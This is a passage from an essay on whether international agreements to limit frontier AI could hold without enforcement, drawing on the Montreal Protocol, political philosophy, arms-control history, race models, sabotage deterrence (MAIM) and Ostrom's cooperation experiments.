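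The trade limits also made staying out less attractive as membership grew. Suppose a country gains 2 by staying out but loses 0.05 for each member that refuses to trade with it. It then does better to join only if there are more than 40 members. The treaty therefore needed enough members at the start, and it could enter into force only when at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it.

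The treaty has been a great success by the usual measures. The original text required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into an almost complete ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996. Every United Nations member state has joined, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals. According to the scientific assessment that the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme coordinated in 2022, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

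It is harder to say how much of this success is due to outcasting. The main producers were developing substitutes, and American officials estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and save it more than $1 trillion in damage, even if no other country joined in. A country that expects such a gain has little temptation to cheat. China and India joined only after rich countries had agreed in 1990 to pay poorer ones for the cost of complying. Barrett had shown in a 1994 model of environmental treaties that a self-enforcing agreement can attract many members mainly when cooperation adds little to what they would do alone. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that countries sign the treaties they would find easy to keep, although a near-total ban was a large change for the industries involved.

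Two later breaches show how the system worked. In 1995 Russia announced that it could not meet the 1996 deadline. The members limited its exports of the chemicals and helped arrange money to close its factories, and Russia stopped production by the end of 2000. The second breach was secret. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and a year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced around half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities tightened their inspections, and emissions soon fell back. Although the gas mixes into an atmosphere that any country can sample, the rise went unreported for about six years, a delay the ozone layer could tolerate.

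Some proposals for frontier AI would use outcasting too, such as by denying an offender chips. But shutting out the United States or China would cost other states more than it would cost the members of the Montreal Protocol to shut out a small importer of refrigerators. The penalty L also has to last. If a state's secret project succeeded, the state might be able to replace what others refused to sell it, and losing their trade would then do little to reduce the value of winning.

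### Why a long future can delay agreement

Fearon objects that earlier theorists treated repeated play as a complete account of cooperation, though it covers only what happens after the parties have agreed on terms. They must first choose one agreement, and there are usually many that both would prefer to none, with each side preferring a different one.

In Fearon's model, two states choose between two such agreements. Each holds out for the one it prefers until one of them gives way, and both are worse off without an agreement in the meantime. After that, they play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Patience gives them a reason to keep the agreement, but it also makes them bargain harder, because better terms are worth more to them over a long future and they lose less by waiting. In one of Fearon's examples, leaders who discount the future by 10 per cent a year take a year on average to agree,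 in the outcome with the most delay. By the same formula, leaders who discounted it by 2 per cent would take five years.

Fearon finds this pattern in trade talks and in the early Cold War. In the Kennedy Round, which cut tariffs in the 1960s, governments made their main concessions only as the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. In June 1955 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles expected waiting to bring better terms, even though the arms race was costly to both sides.

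These cases are suggestive, but Fearon does not claim to have tested the theory systematically. He also concedes that delay may be shorter when states can offer compromises instead of choosing between two fixed agreements. Long arguments over terms do not show that enforcement is a minor problem, because states that think no agreement would hold may not negotiate at all, or may sign something vague.

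The United States and China would have plenty to bargain over in a halt on frontier AI. Freezing development at its present level would preserve the leader's advantage, and the leader would have to give that up if the other side were allowed to catch up first. A state that thought it was gaining ground would have reason to wait. In Fearon's model, states agree sooner when having no agreement is worse for them, so a shared fear of disaster should help. But the model also assumes that the same two agreements remain available however long the states wait, whereas AI systems would keep improving during the talks, and inspectors might find the later systems harder to control.

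States could lower the stakes by making shorter agreements. Fearon finds that they settle sooner when the benefits of cooperation will last only a limited period, because better terms are then worth less. By this reasoning, a two-year halt that both sides could renew would be easier to agree on than a permanent one. But if a government doubted that its rival would renew, it would have less to lose by cheating before the two years were up.

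## The view that law binds through consent and habit

Some writers think that people and states usually keep an obligation because they accepted it, regard it as a duty and are used to acting on it, and that they seldom work out whether they would gain by breaking it. Hobbes and Hume both explain promise-keeping mainly by what a party would lose if it broke its word, which these writers think misdescribes most obedience to law.

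### Obligation without a common power

The English philosopher John Locke, in *Two Treatises of Civil Government* (1689), also imagines people living without a government. Unlike Hobbes, he thinks they are already under a moral law that reason can discover, and that this law obliges them to keep their promises. His example is a bargain between a Swiss and an Indian in the woods of America. They have no common ruler, but each owes the other what he promised because, as Locke writes in the *Second Treatise*, "keeping of Faith belongs to Men, as Men". He puts the rulers of independent communities in the same position, so on his account a treaty obliges two kings even though neither is subject to anyone.

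Locke doubted that people would reliably do what they owed. He argued that without a government, everyone may enforce the moral law and everyone judges his own case, so quarrels are hard to end. He thought this was a good reason to set up a government. His argument shows that an unenforced promise can create a duty, but it gives much less reason to expect anyone to fulfil it.

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), proposed a league of free states with no power to coerce its members. Unlike a peace treaty, which ends one war, the league would try to end all wars. Kant hoped it would form around a powerful republic and gradually spread. He expected republics to be peaceful because the citizens, who must fight and pay for any war, would have to consent to it first.

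Kant had earlier wanted a stronger federation. According to Kleingeld (2006), in *Kant's Theory of Peace*, he argued in 1784 for one that could enforce common laws on its members, much as Saint-Pierre had. By 1795 he had several objections to a single world state. Many nations under one ruler would be one nation, so there would be no law between nations left to discuss. States also already have laws of their own, and so have "outgrown compulsion" by others. Kleingeld explains that a person who leaves a lawless condition for almost any state gains the protection of law, but a people that already governs itself lawfully could lose by being forced into a federation, and the force would override its right to make its own laws. In a supplement to the 1795 essay, Kant adds that laws weaken as a government's territory grows, so a world state would turn into a despotism and then collapse into anarchy.

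Kant supported the league only half-heartedly. He wrote that reason demands a world republic, that states refuse to join one, and that the league is only a "negative surrogate" under which war could break out at any time. Most scholars think he settled for the league, and a few think he really wanted the coercive federation. Kleingeld argues that he saw the league as the only legitimate route to a federation, which states would have to join by choice.

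Kant also thought little of the international law of his day. He said that the codes of Grotius and other jurists had no legal force, because states stand under no common power, and that the jurists' arguments had never led a state to give up a plan. Kant does condemn rulers who sign a peace while secretly planning to resume the war, so Robert Latta went too far, in his preface to a 1903 translation, in taking him to mean that treaties between independent nations bind only while neither side gains by denouncing them. Still, Kant's league depends less on respect for law than on citizens who refuse to bear the burdens of war. Such public resistance would be a weak check on frontier AI, because China is not a republic in Kant's sense, American voters do not decide which systems companies train, and people disagree about the dangers of AI far more than about those of war.

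### Austin's sovereign and Hart's reply

The English jurist John Austin would have denied that a treaty is law. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), he defined a law as a command that a sovereign backs with the threat of punishment. A sovereign is a person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that habitually obeys no one else. No one has this position over states, so Austin classed international law as "positive morality", rules that only opinion supports, like a code of honour.

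The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked this definition in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If a gunman orders a bank clerk to hand over money, the clerk is obliged to do it but has no obligation to. Hart thought obligations exist where people treat a rule as a standard for everyone's conduct and criticise those who break it. In the tenth chapter, he finds this attitude among states. They base claims on international rules, admit claims against themselves, and cite other states' breaches to justify reprisals. A state that breaks a rule usually hides or disputes the facts, and seldom denies that the rule binds it.

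Austin's followers could answer that a sovereign state is bound only by what it has chosen to accept. Hart replied that some rule must still make that consent binding, and consent cannot have created that rule. *Pacta sunt servanda* raised the same point about the Vienna Convention. Morss (2005), in *Sources of Doubt, Sources of Duty*, reads Hart's rejection of the command theory as a critique of state sovereignty too.

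Hart accepted, for much the same reasons as Hobbes, that law within a country needs organised punishment. He thought states were different. An invasion is public, and even a strong state takes a large risk by starting a war. States are also so unequal in strength that nobody can guarantee that the defenders of the law will be stronger than the offender, so trying to punish a state might be very dangerous and add little to the deterrents that already exist. Punishing a state over frontier AI might be very dangerous too. But a training run can be kept secret, unlike an invasion, so the natural deterrent Hart relied on would be weaker.

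Lesser (2014), in *H.L.A. Hart on International Law*, agrees with Hart that international law is genuine law, though it differs from the law of a state. Hart also claimed that international law is not a legal system, because he thought it lacked a legislature, courts with compulsory jurisdiction, and an agreed test of which rules are valid. This claim has been less well received. Jeremy Waldron, in *International Law*, praises Hart on sovereignty and sanctions but criticizes him on this point. Mehrdad Payandeh argues in *The concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart* that Hart compared international law with private and criminal law, and that the contrast is less convincing once constitutional law is included. A supreme court that rules against its own government, for instance, has no army to make the government obey.

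Hart's argument concerns the legal sense of "binding". If he is right, a treaty on frontier AI could impose legal duties on the United States and China without an enforcer, but it would not follow that either country would comply.

### How often states keep their obligations

Louis Henkin, an American international lawyer, gave the best-known answer in *How Nations Behave*, first published in 1968. He wrote that almost all nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". Much international law covers routine matters such as cross-border flights, foreign mail and diplomatic immunity. Routine compliance doesn't make the news but an invasion does, so people who judge international law by the news will think that states break it more often than they do.

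Lawyers often repeat Henkin's sentence, but in *On Compliance* (1993), Chayes and Chayes wrote that they knew of nobody who had supplied evidence for it and doubted that anyone could. Iraq, for example, always respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and anyone measuring its compliance would have to decide how many respected borders offset an invasion. Chayes and Chayes thought the opposite claim, that states break their word whenever it suits them, was just as impossible to prove. They adopted general compliance as a working assumption because it helped them study how to improve treaties. The political scientist Beth Simmons noted in a 1998 review that even leading sceptics about legal constraint, such as Hans Morgenthau, accepted that compliance was fairly widespread.

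Even if Henkin was right, his observation is only limited reassurance about a treaty that a single breach could ruin. Suppose that each of two states has a 1 per cent chance each year of starting a secret project that decides the contest. Each would keep the treaty 99 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one would start such a project within twenty years is about one third.

### The managerial model

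Chayes and Chayes give three reasons why states tend to comply. First, governments have little time to reconsider old decisions, so officials follow a treaty unless something important has changed. Anyone who proposes an open breach has to persuade the rest. Second, negotiation shapes what a government wants. Before the ozone talks of the 1980s, American agencies from the Commerce Department to NASA had to agree on a common position, and officials who negotiate a treaty often have to carry it out later. Third, officials feel that they ought to obey the law, and expect others to. If the Soviet Union had built a national missile defence when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have made some military response, but building one in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 would have damaged the whole relationship for years.

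Such habits constrained even the Reagan administration, which badly wanted missile defences in space. Congress insisted that tests of these defences respect the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, so the Defense Department set up a legal unit to check each test against detailed internal rules. According to Chayes and Chayes, the department applied the rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. The United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests that were checked in the same way. Likewise, an AI developer's lawyers could certify in good faith that a system complied with a treaty without giving a rival government any reason to believe it.

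If states generally mean to comply, most breaches have some cause other than a decision to cheat. Chayes and Chayes often trace them to unclear terms. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. Some Soviet radars stood up to 400 kilometres from the border, and it was debatable whether that counted as the edge. A training cap would cause similar disputes, for example over whether it covered compute used to produce training data.

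Other states lack the capacity to comply. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported how much of the controlled chemicals they used. Most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help to collect the figures. Rich countries can fail too when a treaty requires them to control private firms. Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both countries had export controls. A government that signed an AI treaty might likewise break it because it did not know what its developers were doing.

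Delay explains some other apparent breaches. START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, gave the two sides seven years to make their cuts, so anyone who judged them by the final limits after three years would have wrongly found both in breach. Human rights treaties are an extreme case, since many governments signed them expecting to change slowly, and some did not really intend to change at all.

Punishment does little about these problems, since a fine does not clarify a vague clause or teach a ministry to collect data. Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend regular reporting, procedures for settling disputes over meaning, and technical and financial help. If a state still does not comply, the others should keep asking it to justify itself. Some of its explanations will be good, and the others can deal with those. Once they have answered every excuse, the state has to choose between obeying and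 openly defying a rule it has accepted, which Chayes and Chayes think even a powerful government finds very uncomfortable.

### What the model predicts for frontier AI

Many environmental agreements began with almost no obligations. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required its members only to cooperate on research into the ozone layer, exchange information and work towards common policies. The Montreal Protocol added limits on CFCs two years later, when scientists largely agreed that these chemicals were damaging the ozone layer, and members turned the limits into a phase-out in 1990. European and North American governments followed the same order on air pollution, signing a general agreement in 1979 and adding limits on sulphur in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988.

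For frontier AI, the model predicts that hard limits, such as a training cap, will work best if governments first share research on the dangers, report serious incidents in a common format and send the same officials to regular meetings. These officials would learn which terms caused confusion and which countries needed help, and might come to agree on what they were trying to prevent. If governments began with the cap instead, the model predicts disputes over its meaning and many accidental breaches. Governments have already set up some dialogues and scientific panels that could serve as a first stage.

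Time is a problem. The United Nations held its first policy meeting on the ozone layer in 1977, thirteen years before the agreement on a phase-out, and AI developers will keep advancing while governments study the matter. Compliance also does not guarantee that a limit is strict enough. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention fully complied with their quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. Developers could likewise obey a training cap and still build a dangerous system below it.

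### Whether it explains only easy treaties

Downs and colleagues object that states comply without punishment mainly because they sign treaties that require little of them. Chayes and Chayes can partly accept this, since they say themselves that negotiators may loosen a treaty's terms when they doubt that the parties will comply, and that many treaties start with low demands so that more states will join. They answer that a treaty can become more demanding as its members learn. The early stages of an AI agreement would then serve to change what governments know and want, and would not need to serve as a test of whether governments would obey a halt.

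The ozone agreements support this answer, but substitutes for CFCs also became available, so it is unclear how much the talks changed what governments wanted. In other hard cases, states used threats. Japan accepted a temporary halt to whaling when the United States threatened trade sanctions. It joined a ban on ivory imports after the United States hinted at sanctions and other members of the wildlife treaty threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto. In the 1970s, American pressure ended plans in South Korea and Taiwan for plants that could have produced plutonium for weapons. Chayes and Chayes report all these cases and allow for coercion against flagrant breaches, so they do not claim that persuasion is always enough. A secret project to build superintelligence would be flagrant, and none of their three usual explanations for a breach would excuse it.

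They also argue that treaties can survive some breaches, much as the police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. Their main example from arms control is a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, which clearly breached the ABM Treaty. The United States found it in 1983 and complained for years, but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar. Chayes and Chayes count this as a success for persuasion, but the United States had also made dismantling the radar a condition of progress on future arms agreements, which is closer to Hume's explanation than to theirs. The United States could safely wait six years because one unfinished radar did not threaten its security, but it could not safely wait that long for a rival to explain a secret data centre.

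## The view that no agreement on frontier AI would hold

Doubts about AI agreements draw on an older scepticism about arms control. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that states hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to agree on limits that matter. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, adds that the United States is reluctant to act on a rival's breach because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, treats hopes for new limits on Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons as wishful thinking. Sceptics of AI agreements think frontier AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because states could gain more by cheating and inspection is more difficult.

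### A lead that might last

If AI systems come to do most AI research, a developer that is a few months ahead could widen its lead by using its systems to build better ones. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect that a state that fully automated this research could reach superintelligence while its rivals were still far behind. They quote Amodei's remark that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The threat of punishment cannot deter a breach that would put the offender out of reach, so an agreement would depend on stopping the breach early.

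Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that any country would get so far ahead. Between 2022 and 2025 China stayed only about six months behind the United States, and it could probably steal an American model if it fell further back. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AI threatens that deterrence, though, states will take dangerous steps to preserve their ability to strike. The sceptics' argument does not depend on whether the winner would gain such power, because a government that believes it would has the same reason to cheat.

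*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what such a prize does to safety. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

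Teams cut their precautions until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the added danger. If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, each team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if this is more than 1. If everyone knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. With *e* at 1 and μ at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

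| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger, because a leader that sees another team close behind takes fewer precautions. At lower enmity, this knowledge can sometimes reduce the danger instead. With *e* at 0.5, μ at 1 and two teams, the risk is 42 per cent if all capabilities are public and 56 per cent if each team knows only its own.

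The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once and cannot respond to what others do. A sceptic could conclude from this model that a failed agreement would be worse than none, because inspectors would have shown each side how close the other was. But in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, where firms can respond, secrecy makes restraint harder. Information about a rival therefore helps if it allows a timely response, and may do harm if it only shows that the race is close. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race, and warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

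### Inspection that exposes too much

The usual explanation for why arms control is rare is that states fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete, since a state could remove its rival's fear by letting the rival's inspectors go anywhere. They argue that states refuse such access because it can help an enemy. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

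In this model, state A monitors state B, which may arm in secret. Let *t* be the chance that A detects an attempt to arm in any one period. Inspection must make *t* high enough to deter B. It must also reveal little enough that A would rather keep the agreement than use what it has learned to attack B or build up its own forces. If the lowest *t* that deters B is higher than the highest *t* that is safe for B, no level of inspection is acceptable to both.

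Suppose that everything in dispute is worth 10 to the two sides together, and that an arms race would waste 1, leaving A with 5 and B with 4. In each period B can pay 0.1 for a one-in-five chance of a secret weapon that would raise its 4 to 8. Both sides count the next period at 0.9 of the present one. B's expected gain from trying is

0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 4) − 0.1 = 0.62.

The agreement saves 1, so that is the most A can offer B for not arming. B loses this reward if the weapon succeeds or if A detects the attempt, so B's expected loss from arming is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*). This loss is at least 0.62 when *t* is about 0.61 or more.

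B's safety sets the upper limit on inspection. A could turn on B after inspecting it, and B could expel the inspectors and arm openly. The agreement must offer each side at least as much as it would get by breaking it in this way. If inspection teaches A nothing useful, the two alternatives are worth a total of 9.72, just within the 10 available. Inspection can therefore improve A's prospects in a conflict by no more than about 0.31.

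Suppose that complete openness, with *t* at 1, would shift 0.6 from B's prospects in a conflict to A's, and that partial openness would shift a proportionate amount. B is safe only if *t* is below about 0.52. But deterring B now requires a *t* of at least 0.72, because A could get more by fighting and so has less to offer. No level of inspection meets both conditions. If complete openness shifted only 0.3, any *t* from about 0.66 upwards would meet both.

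Against the sceptics, the model also implies that some agreement would always be possible, however large the prize for cheating, if inspection revealed only whether B was complying. With perfect inspection, A would learn of a breach at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. For frontier AI, however, A's response might be slower if it had closed its own projects and its researchers had found other work.

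Coe and Vaynman's evidence includes the American conflict with Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was trying to bring down Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed access to his palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes and also protected him. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

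Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily follow the years of work on a battleship. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft, which states could quickly expand with civilian workers and factories. Inspectors could have checked such limits, but the British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far Britain's war stocks had fallen, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

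In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then decided it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections. American negotiators had devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there.

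These records show that governments did refuse inspections because of what the inspections might expose. They are weaker evidence of how often this prevented an agreement. Coe and Vaynman chose only three settings, though these account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Domestic politics also matters. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that political upheaval within a country, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

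Frontier AI has some of the features that make arms control difficult. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that states want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones. The same data centre might train a commercial model and run military software, so an inspector could learn secrets worth stealing and the location of a target. But the largest data centres are hard to hide, and many belong to private companies rather than armies. A neutral inspectorate could avoid exposing this information by reporting only whether each side was complying, if both sides trusted it and neither could infiltrate it.

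### Sabotage in place of promises

Rivals that cannot trust each other's promises might restrain each other with threats. Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and Hendrycks and Khoja have since defended it. A great power would expect a rival with superintelligence either to dominate it or to lose control of the system, so it would sabotage the rival's project before that project succeeded. If both sides expected this, neither would gain much by racing, and both would slow down without promising anything.

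Sabotage could escalate from covert interference and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are easy targets because their data centres are huge, most laboratories have poor security and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives precedents, including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and suggests that a regime of mutual sabotage may arise by default. It would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects.

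A threat also needs a red line, the point at which sabotage would begin. The proposal suggests drawing it when thousands of AI systems start doing AI research entirely by themselves. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that automation increases gradually. A state could advance in steps each too small to justify an attack, and progress after the last step might be too fast to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the last stage would probably take months or years, and that a threat can deter without a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. This reply is reasonable for an extreme act but offers less guidance on a series of small ones.

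Visibility is a harder problem. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers might hide data centres underground or spread training across many sites, and that a rival may misjudge even a project it can see. Supporters of MAIM expect threats to win inspection rights. MIRI calls this circular, since a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity that it needs those rights to detect. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it does not help a sceptic who thinks cheating on an agreement would be too easy to hide, because sabotage also depends on finding the secret project in time.

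Even successful sabotage might only cause delay. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state threatened with sabotage may see little reason to stop its programme, since it would lose the programme either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful even if the rival keeps going, since the rival must devote resources to protection and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate.

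There is also the danger of war. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Wildeford and Delaney think China might prefer to risk American dominance than to risk nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja believe a race would carry such risks anyway, and that agreeing on the steps of escalation would reduce them. They also want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But leaving a valuable industry open to attack would itself require each state to trust that its rival was doing the same.

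Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates a 25 per cent chance that this kind of deterrence will delay AI development by at least six months. He takes the case in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, and multiplies three personal estimates:

- a 70 per cent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if America alone builds superintelligence
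- a 60 per cent chance that China then acts
- a 60 per cent chance that America then backs down

He treats these as largely independent, although he says himself that China would be less likely to act if it expected America to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not reject agreements, but they think wary rivals would accept a halt only if they could detect and stop violations. They also think deterrence could develop into a system of international verification. On this view, rivals could use the threat of sabotage to enforce an agreement as well as in place of one.

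### An authority too strong to trust

Some critics worry more that an authority would succeed than that it would fail. To find and stop every secret project, it might have to monitor chips and researchers everywhere and override governments that resisted. The American investor Peter Thiel told the *New York Times* in June 2025 that people who worry about AI and other catastrophes tend to propose world government as the remedy, and that he feared the remedy could be worse. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar argument earlier, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that the totalitarian states of the twentieth century were weakened by the example of freer and richer neighbours. A world government would have no neighbours, so a tyrant who captured it might be very hard to remove.

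The danger depends on what the authority does. One that only enforced a training cap could misuse its inspectors and sanctions, but it would not control a superintelligence. One that ran the world's only frontier project would have the same means of dominance that the agreement was meant to deny any single state. Armstrong and colleagues advise merging teams to reduce their number, which leads towards the second kind. Dividing control among several governments would make either kind harder to capture, but if each government could veto action against itself, the authority could not stop the states most able to cheat.

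This objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that a short lead in AI could become lasting dominance. If that claim is right, a race could also end with one government or company that no one can restrain, so a joint authority should be compared with that winner rather than with today's balance of power. People who expect leads to stay small can oppose a powerful authority more consistently, but they also have less reason to think that states would break an agreement to get ahead.

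## Whether unenforced promises are kept: experiments and treaty statistics

Researchers can test Hobbes's claim about covenants without the sword on a small scale by paying people to play a game in which cheating is profitable and nobody enforces promises. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) reports the best-known experiments of this kind. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist, later shared the Nobel prize in economics for her research on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and forests.

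### A shared resource in the laboratory

In each round, eight players at separate terminals each divided 25 tokens between two investments. (An easier version gave them 10.) One investment paid 5 cents a token. The other behaved like a fishery, where each boat catches less as more boats go out. If the group put in X tokens altogether, this investment paid 23X − 0.25X² cents, which the players shared in proportion to their tokens. After subtracting the 5 cents that each token could have earned elsewhere, the group's gain from the shared resource was

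18X − 0.25X² cents.

This gain is largest, at 324 cents, when X is 36, or 4.5 tokens a player. It falls to 128 cents when X is 64 and to nothing when X is 72. But if seven players keep to 4.5 tokens, the eighth can raise its own gain from about 40 cents to about 102 by putting in 20. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) explains that game theory predicts 8 tokens from each player, or 64 in all. The prediction is the same if the players are allowed to talk, because nobody outside the game makes them keep their promises.

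In some groups, the players sat in a circle before every round after the tenth, agreed on a plan if they could, and went back to their terminals to choose in private. They saw only the group's total, so they could tell that someone had cheated but not who. Other groups could not talk but saw what each player had invested, and a player could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. A third set of groups talked once before they could fine each other. Some experienced players talked once and decided whether to have fines and how large to make them.

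With 25 tokens each, the groups reached these shares of the largest possible gain. Published summaries give two figures for repeated talk.

| What the players could do | Share of the largest gain | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 62% or 73% | – |
| Fines but no talk | 39% | Costs wiped out the improvement |
| One talk, then fines that the experimenters set | 85% | 69% |
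| One talk, group chose to have fines | 93% | 90% |
| One talk, group chose not to have fines | 56% | – |

Players who could talk but not fine each other did much better than those who could fine but not talk, the opposite of what Hobbes would suggest. Players who could not talk used fines often, mostly against those who took too much. But a few players who had been fined took revenge on low investors, whom they suspected of fining them.

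Players broke their agreements more often when they could gain more by cheating. In the groups that talked before every round, they did so 13 per cent of the time with 25 tokens and 5 per cent of the time with 10. A player with 10 tokens could gain at most about 76 cents by cheating on the best plan, and the 10-token groups came close to the largest gain they could make together. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that agreements become harder to keep as cheating becomes more profitable.

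Many players seem to have felt bound by what they had said. Fear of losing future cooperation does not fully explain why they kept their word, since they knew the session would last no more than two hours. They were indignant when the total came out too high and scolded the unknown cheat, who often went back to the agreed amount. Hart similarly described obligation as a rule that people use to criticise one another.

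The four groups that chose their own fines did best, and their members broke agreements only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent in the two groups that declined fines. But the four groups may have been more cooperative to begin with. The groups with fines set by the experimenters are better evidence that fines help people who have already talked, because those groups did not choose whether to have fines.

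Players also could not refuse to pay these fines, because the computer collected the money once other players had decided whom to fine. A group of states that fined the United States or China would have to collect the money itself, with no guarantee of success.

### From students to states

Many other experiments have found that talking increases cooperation. Daniel Balliet, whose 2010 review Ostrom cites, combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, which means the average person who could communicate cooperated more than roughly 84 per cent of those who could not. Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect than written messages (1.21 standard deviations against 0.46). *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes a game in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens.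 Talking raised their harvests, and the benefit lasted after the talking stopped, but costly fines did not raise harvests.

Talking works much less well if some players are left out. Walker and other colleagues later let only six of the eight players talk. When the two outsiders could invest freely, the six reached an agreement only 31 per cent of the time and then broke it half the time. The whole group got 6 per cent of the possible gain. Because the players saw only the total, a cheat among the six could blame the outsiders. When the experimenters kept each outsider's investment between 4 and 12 tokens, the six agreed 98 per cent of the time and the group got 80 per cent of the possible gain. A partial agreement on frontier AI would have the same weakness if its members could measure only the total compute in use and not who was using it.

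Ostrom reports that more than 200 Colombian villagers who used local forests behaved in broadly the same way as students. In a further experiment, players in five villages could talk to each other, while players in five others faced a limit set at the best level for the group. Players facing the limit had a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection in each round and paid a penalty if caught exceeding it. They took more from the forest than those who could talk. Ostrom treats this as evidence that outside rules can crowd out people's own willingness to cooperate. But the inspections were also weak, since at those odds a penalty must be more than sixteen times the gain from cheating to deter a purely selfish player.

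Ostrom's team also compared published studies of real fisheries and irrigation systems. In every group that managed its own resource, members watched one another and punished rule-breakers. None used the theorists' threat to end cooperation for ever after one breach. The systems that lasted usually began with small punishments and increased them for repeated offences. This record supports Hume's belief that people can keep agreements without a sovereign, but it suggests that they seldom do so without some punishment.

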